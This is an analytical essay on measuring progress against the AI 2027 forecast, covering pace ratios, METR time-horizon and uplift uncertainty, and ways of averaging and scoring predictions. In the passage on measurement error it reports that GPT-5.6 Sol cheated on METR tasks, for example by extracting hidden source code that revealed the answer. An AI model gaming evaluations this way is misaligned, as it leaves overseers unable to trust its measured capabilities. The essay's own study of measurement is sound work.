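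Revenue is easier, because companies earn it continuously. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion at the end of 2025, against the scenario's $18 billion, which gives a level ratio of 1.11. If the scenario's revenue grows exponentially from there to $55 billion a year later, it passes $20 billion in early February 2026. OpenAI was therefore about five weeks ahead nine months after the start date, a time ratio of 1.13. Calculating the time ratio requires only the start date and the part of the scenario's path near the observed value. The gain ratio depends on revenue at the start, and would be 1.17 with a hypothetical starting revenue of $6 billion or 1.25 with $10 billion.

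### One month late or a third too slow

In early October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* compared the scenario's August predictions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out on 29 September. The model scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified using parallel attempts and 62% on OSWorld-Verified. Each score was three points below the prediction, and the post called the result one month late. Commenters described progress as 20–25% slower than predicted, 33% slower, or on course to take 40–50% longer.

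Much of this disagreement is about units. The post's author accepted that AI had taken five months instead of four and called that 25% slower. But taking 25% longer means moving at 1/1.25 = 0.80 of the predicted speed, which is 20% slower. The two harshest critics nearly agreed with each other. One said progress was taking 40–50% longer than predicted, which corresponds to a pace of between 0.67 and 0.71. The other compared rates and said 33% slower, because SWE-bench scores had risen 12 points in six months, or 2 a month, when the scenario implied 15 points in five months, or 3 a month. That is a pace of 0.67.

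The difference between 0.80 and 0.67 comes from the three missing points. Calling the result "one month late" treats 82% as if it were 85%. At the predicted 3 points a month, the path passed 82% a month before 85%, around the end of July, so the real lag was two months. AI had covered four months of the path in six, which again gives 0.67.

How much such a miss matters depends on whether the delay or the pace stays constant afterwards. The post places the scenario's "really crazy stuff" around January 2027, 21 months after publication. If AI stays one month behind, that moves to February. If it keeps moving at 0.80 of the predicted speed, the same events take 26 months and arrive in June. One commenter objected that a delay in these early predictions doesn't mean all the others will be late by the same factor.

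Results on the two benchmarks soon supported that objection. About eight months later, a commenter who had been tracking 53 of the scenario's claims wrote that scores on SWE-bench Verified had reached 85% roughly 10–12 months after the target date. Counting from the end of August, the forecast allowed five months and the actual time was 15 to 17, a time ratio of about 0.3.

The opposite happened with OSWorld. On 3 October an agent system built on GPT-5 scored 70% on the corrected version. *Checking in on AI-2027* still counted this as about a month late, because the score had passed 65% after August. But the scenario also predicts 80% for early 2026, and a straight line from 65% to 80% passes 70% only in late October or November. By that measure, OSWorld had gone from a lag to a lead in four days. After a jump, an indicator can be late by the date it crossed a threshold but ahead by its current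 position on the forecast path.

### The same ratio in project management

Project managers also need to know how fast work is moving relative to a plan. In earned value management, they give each piece of work a value, usually its budgeted cost. Planned value (PV) is the value of the work that should be complete by now, and earned value (EV) is the value of the work that is complete. The schedule performance index, SPI = EV/PV, is a level ratio, and it is also a gain ratio because a project starts from zero.

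The Project Management Institute's *The time dependence of CPI and SPI for software projects* describes a well-known fault in the index. Planned value stops rising on the planned completion date, while earned value keeps rising until the work is finished. The two are equal at that point, so the index is 1 no matter how late the project was.

Earned schedule avoids this by measuring in time. In Lipke's (2007) version, the manager counts the complete periods of the plan that the earned value covers and adds a fraction for the period in progress. The total is the earned schedule (ES), the time the plan allowed for the work done, which equals s − t₀. Dividing ES by the actual time (AT) gives the time ratio, SPI(t) = ES/AT, and ES − AT is the lag with its sign reversed.

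Here is an invented project with equal amounts of work in each of ten planned months, and a team that works at 80% of the planned speed:

| Months passed | Planned value | Earned value | SPI | Earned schedule | SPI(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 40% | 0.80 | 4 months | 0.80 |
| 10 | 100% | 80% | 0.80 | 8 months | 0.80 |
| 12 | 100% | 96% | 0.96 | 9.6 months | 0.80 |
| 12.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 10 months | 0.80 |

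The value-based index starts to improve only after the deadline, although the team never speeds up. Lipke reports that earned-schedule forecasts of project length do about as well as the older methods in the early and middle stages, and better in the late stage.

Benchmarks, like projects, have an end point. Once a predicted score has levelled off near 100%, the level ratio of any AI that eventually reaches that score approaches 1, even if it gets there years late. Revenue, computing power and time horizons have no such end point. If they grow exponentially but more slowly than predicted, their level ratio approaches zero. In both cases the level ratio changes even though the speed along the predicted path stays the same.

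### Where the calculation fails

Small differences can change all of these ratios substantially when little time has passed. A one-month delay gives a time ratio of 0.83 for a model predicted five months ahead and 0.96 for one predicted two years ahead. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* acknowledged that a one-month delay in a release could change its results, but still estimated that the first milestones might take twice as long as predicted. It calculated that stretching the whole scenario by that factor would move self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029. Lifland agreed that the early scores should push forecasts slightly later, but thought the post concluded too much from a few data points.

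When a path is flat, many dates match the same value. The largest training run, for example, stays the same size until a company completes a bigger one. OpenBrain's public model in late 2025 uses 10²⁷ FLOP, and larger runs need new datacentres. A real training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would match every date until the next larger run. Using the earliest matching date is workable, though the lag then grows with every month that the path stays flat. A path that rises and falls can pass the same value twice, so the grader has to use other evidence to decide which date applies. A nearly flat path also makes the gain ratio sensitive to noise. If the path predicts a rise of one point, an actual rise of three gives a pace of 3x, even if the difference is noise.

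When the predicted path rises but the indicator doesn't, the pace is zero. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which came out before the scenario. In August the survey that Lifland and colleagues use to track public attention to AI also showed no progress since the start. They called this their biggest predictive error but wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. Taken literally, a pace of zero means that the indicator will never reach the predicted value. It is safer to report that the indicator hasn't moved and to check whether it still measures what the forecaster had in mind.

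The calculation also fails once an indicator passes the end of its predicted path. The scenario's SWE-bench path stops at 85% in mid-2025, so a score of 90% has no matching date. Measured against the old target, its gain ratio would be 18/13 = 1.38, which looks like a big lead even though AI reached 85% most of a year late. Extending the path would mean making a new forecast after the fact. A grader can instead record the time ratio on the day the indicator crosses the last predicted value, then stop using the indicator. Lifland and colleagues removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from their August 2026 grading.

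## Error in measuring where AI stands

The pace formulas use the observed value as if it were exact. For many indicators it is an estimate, and any error in it carries into the ratio. The errors are largest for time horizons and uplift, which are also the indicators that matter most for judging whether AI is starting to speed up its own development.

### How METR's intervals arise

METR uses bootstrapping to estimate how far chance could have moved a time horizon. It draws new sets of task families, tasks and runs at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and fits its logistic curve again each time. The middle 95% of the resulting time horizons is the 95% interval.

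Much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the test happens to include. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always fails on another third. Rerunning it on the same tasks would therefore reveal little about how it would do on different ones.

The interval widens as models come to succeed at nearly every task in the test. METR can locate the point where the curve crosses 50% only if the test includes tasks that the model often fails. Without them, the 50% point could lie almost anywhere beyond the longest tasks, so the upper limit rises much further than the lower one.

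METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR thought the upper limit was probably noise from limited data. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose slightly, to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and about 12 hours.

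Newer models soon outgrew the larger test as well. These are METR's estimates as of October 2026, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* takes from METR's data file:

| Model | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | 80% time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |
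| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) |

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. It described Mythos Preview's time horizon as "at least 16 hours", although its data file lists 17.4 hours.

For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the 80% time horizon has a narrower interval in relative terms than the 50% time horizon, because it falls where the test has more tasks. But it also depends on how steeply METR's logistic curve falls. If β is the curve's steepness, the 80% time horizon is the 50% time horizon multiplied by 4^(−1/β). METR's 80% estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 27 to 49 minutes after METR enlarged the test and corrected a mistake in the fitting, while the 50% estimate barely changed. The AI Futures Project used the 80% time horizon in its February grading, so such revisions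 directly affect its result.

The intervals also leave out errors in the estimated human times for tasks. METR measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest, and each task keeps its assigned time in every bootstrap draw. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the estimated times as one reason not to take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

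### From the interval to the ratio

Suppose a predicted path starts at 60 minutes and doubles every four months. Sixty minutes is METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out nine months before Opus 4.5. On a path with doubling time D, the time ratio is

D × log₂(y / y₀) / (T − t₀)

Opus 4.5's first estimate, 289 minutes, is 2.27 doublings above 60 minutes. The predicted path takes 9.1 months to rise that far, so the ratio is 9.1/9, or about 1.0. The lower limit of the interval is 0.86 doublings above the start, which gives a ratio of 0.38, and the upper limit is 4.35 doublings above, which gives 1.93. This one measurement is therefore compatible with AI moving at anywhere from less than half to nearly twice the predicted speed.

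An error of one doubling in the observed value changes the ratio by D / (T − t₀), which is 0.44 after nine months and 0.17 after two years.

The starting value is also uncertain. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes. Taking the start as exactly 60 minutes gives a ratio of 1.07 for Opus 4.5 on the enlarged test, with a range of 0.67–1.60. Including the uncertainty in the start widens the range to about 0.53–1.74, if the two errors are independent.

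A trend fitted to many models narrows the range, because their individual errors tend to average out and the models cover a longer period. If each measurement has a standard error of s doublings, the slope of a line through n of them has a standard error of

s / (σ√n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the release dates. For eleven models spread evenly over three years, this comes to about s/38 per month. Two models nine months apart give √2 × s/9, or about s/6, which is roughly six times as large.

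METR's data show a smaller but still substantial improvement:

| Measurement | Ratio to a path that doubles every four months | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, first estimate | 1.01 | 0.38–1.93 |
| Opus 4.5, enlarged test | 1.07 | 0.67–1.60 |
| Trend since 2023, enlarged test (doubling every 131 days) | 0.93 | 0.76–1.14 |

The trend is a rate ratio over a different period, one that includes two years of progress before the forecast began. If AI sped up in 2025, a trend line starting in 2023 partly hides the speedup. Starting the line in 2024 gives a doubling time of 89 days and a ratio of 1.37, but with fewer models to average over.

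Some errors affect all models alike and cancel out. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, both y and y₀ double, and the ratio stays the same. Errors that affect only long tasks don't cancel out, because the early models' time horizons depend mostly on short tasks. If METR overestimates the human times of long tasks by 50%, Opus 4.5's time horizon could be up to 1.5 times too long, which would raise the nine-month ratio by up to 0.26.

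Changing the set of tasks can have a similar effect. When METR enlarged its test, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the ratio from 0.74 to 0.93 even though the models hadn't changed.

Cheating on the tests makes the observed value even less certain. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, which is its standard practice, 71 hours if it dropped those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. These estimates, sixteen months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correspond to ratios of 0.87, 1.54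 and more than 2.0 on the same path. METR considered none of the estimates robust. OpenAI's other test results suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals, which makes 270 hours hard to believe.

METR then added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. The working-week figure is much rougher than the 4 hours 49 minutes METR once gave for Opus 4.5, and it applies to work that a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR staff,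 who judged none of them useful.

Naam estimates that the 80% time horizon for real work inside AI companies is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, respectively 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark scores imply. A constant gap would cancel out of the pace ratio, as a constant error in human times does, so we need to know whether the gap is growing.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Logistic curves through those two groups put the 50% time horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. On the same curves, the 80% time horizon hardly moved, from about 13 minutes to 16. These are crude extrapolations from two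 groups of tasks, but the October figure agrees with Naam's. They suggest that the gap is growing at 80% success, while at 50% AI's progress on real work is much closer to the benchmark trend.

### Why estimates of uplift differ so much

METR's 2025 trial randomly decided, task by task, whether experienced open-source developers could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), which is an uplift of 0.84x (1/1.19). The developers believed that AI was making them faster, and on average they overestimated its effect on their time by 40 percentage points.

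METR (2026) ran a second trial starting in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speedup was probably higher, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

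In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. If the developer submits all ten, the measured uplift is 1.45x. If they hold back the three on which AI helps most, it is 1.11x.

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's guesses about how they would have worked without AI. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported a 3x increase in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x increase in the value of their work, depending on how METR worded the question.

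Speed and value differ because people change what they work on. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build a small website in four hours, about a tenth of the working week, when it would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even with no speed-up on the rest of the week's work, the calculation is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

or an uplift of 3.9x in speed. Without AI, however, the researcher would never have spent three weeks on that website. If it is worth twice as much as four hours of ordinary work, the uplift in value is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1x. METR considers value the better guide to AI research, though it is also harder for people to judge.

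The answers about value may still be too high. METR's staff, who know about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical.

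The largest reported gains come from Anthropic's employees, who estimated in informal Slack polls in October 2026 that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR called this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic's summary of that survey had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

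| Source | Quantity | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR trial, early 2025 | Measured speed | 0.84x (0.72–0.98x) |
| METR trial from August 2025, returning developers | Measured speed | 1.22x (0.92–1.61x) |
| METR trial from August 2025, new developers | Measured speed | 1.04x (0.92–1.18x) |
| METR survey, early 2026 | Self-reported value | 1.4–2x |
| METR survey, early 2026 | Self-reported speed | 3x |
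| Anthropic polls, October 2026 | Self-reported speed | Up to 12x |

Part of the spread is real, because AI improved a great deal between early 2025 and October 2026, and Anthropic's staff use it more heavily than most open-source developers do. But the second trial and the survey are only months apart, and the gap between 1.04x and 3x is too large for better models alone to explain. Selection probably makes the trial's figure too low, and the survey's speed figure is probably too high as a measure of useful work.

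The pace figure depends heavily on which of these measurements is used. Suppose a forecaster predicted that uplift would rise from 1.1x to 1.5x by early 2026. The gain ratio is negative with the new developers' 1.04x, 0.30 with the returning developers' 1.22x, 2.25 with a self-reported value of 2x, and 4.75 with the self-reported speed of 3x.

Using one source throughout removes part of the bias, because if people always exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, its growth rate is still correct. But growth rates also differ between surveys. METR's respondents put the uplift in the value of their work at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x a year later, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every seven months. In Anthropic's surveys, it doubled about every two months.

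### Three choices that move the observed value

A grader must first decide whether to count unreleased models. For early 2026, Metavert cites METR's estimate of an 80% time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the best public models and 3 to 4 hours for the companies' internal ones. If the time horizon doubles every four months, counting internal models puts the measured state of AI four to six months further ahead.

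Whether to measure public or internal models depends on the prediction. The research speed-ups in AI 2027 come from models that OpenBrain uses internally, so measuring public models would understate progress toward those speed-ups. Public models are the right ones to measure for a prediction about products on sale. If a pace ratio starts with a public model and ends with an internal one, it counts the gap between public and internal models as progress.

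Including unreleased models can change the apparent shape of the trend. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting acceleration. Anthropic's technical report on its model Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up in the company's progress at 1.7x. METR estimated 1.9x and explained that its figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

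Graders also have to choose between the best reported score and a score from standard test conditions. METR runs each model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its steps. When METR compared two scaffolds on the same tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon was 9 minutes with one and 6 minutes with the other, and o3's was 94 minutes and 78 minutes. On the four-month path, the difference for GPT-4o equals about two and a half months of progress.

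The best score also tends to be too high, because the top result is more likely to have benefited from a lucky error. Suppose five models have the same true time horizon, and each measurement has a 95% interval of a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five measurements will typically be about 1.5 times the true value, a difference equal to more than two months of progress on the same path. Standard conditions don't remove this bias, but fitting a trend through all the leading models does, because the trend doesn't rely on the luckiest result.

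Finally, a measurement can be accurate but measure the wrong thing. AI 2027 predicts that OpenBrain will be protected against criminal hackers and insider threats by mid-2026, but leaves it unclear whether AI agents count as insiders. If they do, Anthropic and OpenAI miss the target, because neither is secure against its own agents. If only the theft of model weights matters, the prediction looks more accurate.

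The paper raises similar doubts about its measure of public salience, meaning how prominent AI is in people's minds. The survey result was flat, while the authors' impression was that AI had become more prominent, and both can be true. For instance, when a survey asks people to name the country's most important problem, they can think about AI far more often than before and still answer with prices or a war.

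But the authors began to doubt the survey only after they scored badly on it, and forecasters have less reason to look for faults in a measure that shows them on pace. Replacing the survey now could raise the overall pace figure even if public attention hadn't changed. It would be fairer to keep the zero on record and add a second measure of attention, with its own starting value from April 2025.

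## Combining many indicators into one percentage

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project scored 15 numerical predictions from AI 2027. Their mean pace was 75% and their median was 84%, but the project reported roughly 65%. It got the lower figure by averaging within each category of predictions and then across categories, which gave results from 58% to 66%.

### Why the graders averaged by category

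Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. In a plain average they get 47% of the weight, which the AI Futures Project thought was too much. Most of its uncertainty about AI timelines is about how much capability a given amount of compute will produce, and graders can track capability directly.

Compute growth was mostly on pace, so giving it less weight lowers the result. If the seven compute predictions averaged exactly 1x, the other eight must have averaged 0.53x:

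(7 × 1 + 8 × 0.53) / 15 ≈ 0.75

Cutting compute's share to a quarter and leaving the rest to the other eight gives

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.53 ≈ 0.65

On that assumption, the weight of compute accounts for the whole gap between 75% and 65%.

Overlap is another reason to limit that weight. Predictions about compute tend to come true or fail together, because they all depend on the same chips, datacentres and budgets. If n predictions have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

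n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, seven compute predictions are worth about 1.3 independent predictions.

On the other hand, companies build datacentres before they train models in them, so compute that is on pace today is some evidence about capabilities that tests can't measure yet. That might justify giving compute more than one category's share of the weight, but hardly 47%.

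The weakness of category averaging is that it also raises the weight of small categories, including uplift, which is the hardest indicator to measure and the one with the disputed starting value. The two uplift predictions have 13% of the weight in a plain average of all 15 predictions, but 25% in an average of four equal categories. The project's reason for giving compute less weight doesn't justify this increase.

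There may be a case for giving coding uplift more weight. From 2027 onward the scenario depends mainly on AI's effect on AI research, and in August the AI Futures Project gave coding uplift the most weight of its three methods for forecasting the Automated Coder. If the graders choose the weight for its relevance to the forecast, they could set it openly instead of letting the number of categories determine it.

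### How much the choice of average matters

Lifland has given results for two of the February categories, 17% for uplift and 80% for revenue and valuation together. Valuation alone was at 44%. If the 80% is the average of one revenue prediction and one valuation prediction, revenue was at 116%.

The example below uses those figures. The other scores and the division into four categories are invented, but the scores reproduce the published mean of 75% and median of 84%.

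| Category | Scores | Category mean |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0, 1.05, 1.10, 1.15, 1.25, 1.40, 1.55 | 1.07 |
| Capability tests | 0.20, 0.30, 0.46, 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Revenue and valuation | 1.16, 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Uplift | 0.17, 0.17 | 0.17 |

The zero stands for a case like the largest training run, which the graders thought had probably not grown since the scenario came out. These are some of the ways to turn the 15 scores into one percentage:

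| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Median of the 15 predictions | 84% |
| Mean of the 15 predictions | 75% |
| Mean of the category means | 62% |
| Median of the category medians | 59% |
| Mean of the category means, without uplift | 77% |
| Mean of the category means, without compute | 47% |
| Geometric mean of the category means | 51% |
| Geometric mean of the 15 predictions | 0% |

These rows all describe the same AI progress. The result depends most on which categories are included. Leaving out uplift moves it about 15 points in one direction, and leaving out compute moves it about as far in the other.

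The median of the 15 predictions is higher than the mean because a few very low scores pull the mean down. The median doesn't depend on how low those scores are, so it would still be 84% if the score of zero were 0.80. This is useful when a low score comes from a bad measurement or a wrong starting value, but it is a drawback when the score is real, because a stalled indicator may be the one holding back all the others.

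The authors think uplift has grown at about the speed they expected, but from a lower starting value. If correcting that value raised both uplift scores in the example to 0.90, the mean of the category means would rise from 62% to 81%, while the median of the 15 predictions would rise only from 84% to 90%. The median is much less sensitive to the wrong starting value here, and it would not change at all if the corrected scores stayed below 0.84.

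Arithmetic averages also give too much weight to indicators that move faster than predicted. If one indicator moves at twice the predicted pace and another at half, their arithmetic mean is 1.25x. Their geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together, is 1x, which treats the two errors as equal and opposite. But a single zero makes any geometric mean zero. Replacing the zero in the example with 0.1 gives a geometric mean of 55%, and replacing it with 0.01 gives 47%. Nobody can measure the growth of secret training runs well enough to tell 0.1 from 0.01.

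The harmonic mean of 2x and 0.5x is lower still, at 0.8x. It is the right average when AI has to get through two stretches of the scenario one after the other. If the scenario allows a year for each, AI finishes the first in six months and the second in two years, taking 30 months instead of 24. But indicators mostly advance at the same time, so the arithmetic mean is a reasonable default, as long as the graders also show the individual scores.

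### From 65% to 75%

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which indicators it included and how it averaged them. Kokotajlo used 75% for his forecast, which is near the bottom of that range. The range reflects only these choices of method, not measurement error. After nine months, a single time-horizon measurement can easily put one category's score off by 0.4, which moves the total by ten percentage points when four categories are weighted equally.

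The 75% is ten points above the February figure, but the graders had also changed what they were measuring:

- They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, because these were old.
- They left out the prediction about the compute budget of DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, because they had too little data on the real value.
- They estimated uplift separately for public models and for models used inside the companies. In February one estimate had served for both.

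Removing old predictions makes sense if the aim is to track current progress, but it can raise the average even when AI has made no progress. The mid-2025 benchmarks included SWE-bench Verified, where AI had made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. In the invented example, dropping the two lowest test scores raises the capability category from 0.45 to 0.65 and the overall result from 62% to 67%, which is half of a ten-point rise. If the late-2025 compute predictions included the largest training run, removing them raised the average further. Omitting DeepCent could have raised or lowered it.

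Some of the change in the remaining scores was real. OpenAI's revenue pulled further ahead of the scenario in early 2026, and by spring Lifland judged that its valuation, which had scored 44%, was about on trend. If the August valuation score was 100% and revenue stayed at 116%, the average for their category rose from 80% to 108%. With four to six equally weighted categories, that adds five to seven points to the total.

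But most of the valuation gain came from growth that had already happened by the February cutoff, when OpenAI's recorded valuation was out of date. Assuming steady growth between its two funding rounds, its true pace at that time was about 80%. Using that figure, the category would already have been at 98% in February. Its real improvement is then ten points, which adds only about two points to the total, plus whatever came from revenue.

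To separate progress from changes in the set, graders can score the new set of predictions on the old date as well:

total change = (new set, August − new set, February) + (new set, February − old set, February)

The first bracket is the change in pace and the second is the effect of changing the set. Statistical offices do something similar with consumer prices when they replace the goods in the basket. Neither grading gives the February result for the August set, so the published totals aren't enough to divide the ten points exactly between the two. The example suggests the changed set could explain about half of the ten points.

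The difference affects how fast AI seems to have moved between the gradings, because both figures are averages since April 2025. Suppose the first covers nine months and the second sixteen. If all ten points are real, the pace over the last seven months was

(0.75 × 16 − 0.65 × 9) / 7 ≈ 0.88

If only five are real, it was 0.76. The first result would mean that AI had almost caught up with the scenario's pace, and the second that it was still about a quarter slower.

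The zero for public attention probably lowered the total. One of the graders later suggested that they should perhaps have left this indicator out, since public attention doesn't affect how fast AI develops. That is a good reason to exclude it when grading a forecast of AI capabilities, but not when grading the whole scenario, which included an incorrect prediction about public attention.

When categories are weighted equally, one that contains only one or two predictions can change the average a lot. If five categories average 75% and one of them is at zero, removing it raises the average to 94%. It would be best to report two totals, one for everything the scenario predicted and another for the indicators that bear on its timeline, and to fix both lists in advance.

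### Counting hits and misses

Many forecasters count how many predictions came true instead of averaging speeds. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 predictions from its 2018–2025 editions, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, and 57% if partly right predictions get half credit.

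How partial hits are scored matters more in a single year. The 2024 and 2025 editions each had three misses, but full hits fell from five to two and partial hits rose from two to five. With half credit for partial hits, the score fell from 60% to 45%. With no credit, it fell from 50% to 20%.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) applies a similar method to AI 2027. Its author, who has no connection with the scenario's authors, divided the scenario into 53 predictions. In April 2026, 14 were confirmed, three were ahead, ten were on track, four were behind, 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable. The author adds up the first three groups to get 27 of 53, or 51%, and calls this "directionally in line" with the AI Futures Project's 65%.

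The two percentages have little to do with each other. The 51% depends first of all on what goes into the denominator:

| What counts as a success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed only | All 53 | 26% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | All 53 | 51% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | The 44 that are testable | 61% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | The 31 that are neither emerging nor untestable | 87% |

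Predictions about 2027 that nobody can test yet lower the 51% figure, even though they aren't evidence of slow progress. Adding 20 more predictions about late 2027 would have lowered the figure to 37% without any change in AI.

Even when it's clear which predictions to count, the hit rate can differ from the pace of progress. Suppose twelve predictions fall due over a year, one at the end of each month, and AI progresses at a steady 0.65 times the forecast pace. The first event comes about two weeks late, and the delay grows with each one after that. A grader who checks each prediction on its due date records no hits, while one who checks all twelve at the end of the year records seven, or 58%.

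| Actual pace | Hits on the due date | Hits by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65x | 0% | 58% |
| 0.95x | 0% | 92% |
| 1x | 100% | 100% |
| 2x | 100% | 100% |

The year-end rate is close to the pace here only because the due dates are evenly spaced. At 0.65x, the year-end rate would be 100% if all twelve predictions were due in June and 0% if all were due in December. Neither rate distinguishes 1x from 2x.

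Timing was the main problem for the State of AI Report. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The next edition marked this as a miss, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. An event that took about four years instead of one would have a pace of 0.25x, but as a miss it gets the same score as a prediction that never comes true. The report defends its one-year limit, and it is right that a forecast without a deadline can't fail. But its misses then include both events that happened late and predictions that were simply wrong.

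The 51% figure also leaves out how early a prediction came true. According to *AI 2027 Tracker*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws on its own. The scenario predicted this for early 2027, about 21 months after its publication, but it happened after about 12. That pace is roughly 1.75x, yet the event counts the same as a prediction that is on track. *AI 2027 Tracker* interprets it as part of a pattern in which risks arrive early while most capability predictions run behind, which a single hit rate cannot show.

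Hit rates have the advantage of covering events that have no speed, such as a government's decision to nationalise AI research. They also make it easy to see which kinds of prediction fail. In July 2026, with half credit for partial hits, the State of AI Report scored 75% on the behaviour of AI companies and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. Each 38% score comes from only four predictions, so changing one verdict could move it by 25 points.

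### Easy, overlapping and self-graded predictions

In May 2025, a month after the scenario came out, another tracker credited AI 2027 with "100% accuracy". *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* found that the predictions behind that score were obvious, very general or already true on the day of publication. One was that the better AI agents are expensive. The same chapter of the scenario also contained the OSWorld and SWE-bench predictions, and AI was behind on both that July.

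A hit rate therefore means little without knowing roughly how likely the events were. The State of AI Report notes that most of its predictions are about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. If ten events each have a 10% chance of happening, a forecaster who picks them at random would get one hit on average, and five would be remarkable. If each has a 95% chance instead, ten hits are more likely than not.

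Easy predictions inflate a pace figure less directly. A statement that was already true has no predicted growth, so graders can't compute a pace for it, and it ends up among the qualitative predictions. The AI Futures Project found most of those on pace in February but admits that some were easy. One was that AI companies would write documents on how a model should behave, which they already did in April 2025. The scenario also made a harder prediction, that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the project put the real lead at zero to two months.

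A numerical forecast is easy when the indicator's growth is already nearly certain. If a company has already ordered the chips for its next datacentre, a forecast of its compute a few months later will probably have a pace near 1x. Seven such forecasts would pull the average towards 1x but add little evidence about whether the scenario's harder predictions will hold.

Overlap between predictions makes both kinds of score look more certain than they are. If the 69 predictions in the State of AI Report's record are independent, its 48% score has a margin of about 12 points either way from chance alone. The same assumption gives a margin of about 13 points for the 53 predictions in *AI 2027 Tracker*, but these all come from one story, in which better models lead to more revenue, more hacking and more government interest. If they contain only as much information as ten independent predictions,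 the margin is about 31 points.

Scorecards can also overlap with each other. The tracker's author checks verdicts against outside sources where possible, including the AI Futures Project's grading. Agreement between the two percentages would therefore be weak confirmation, even if they measured the same thing.

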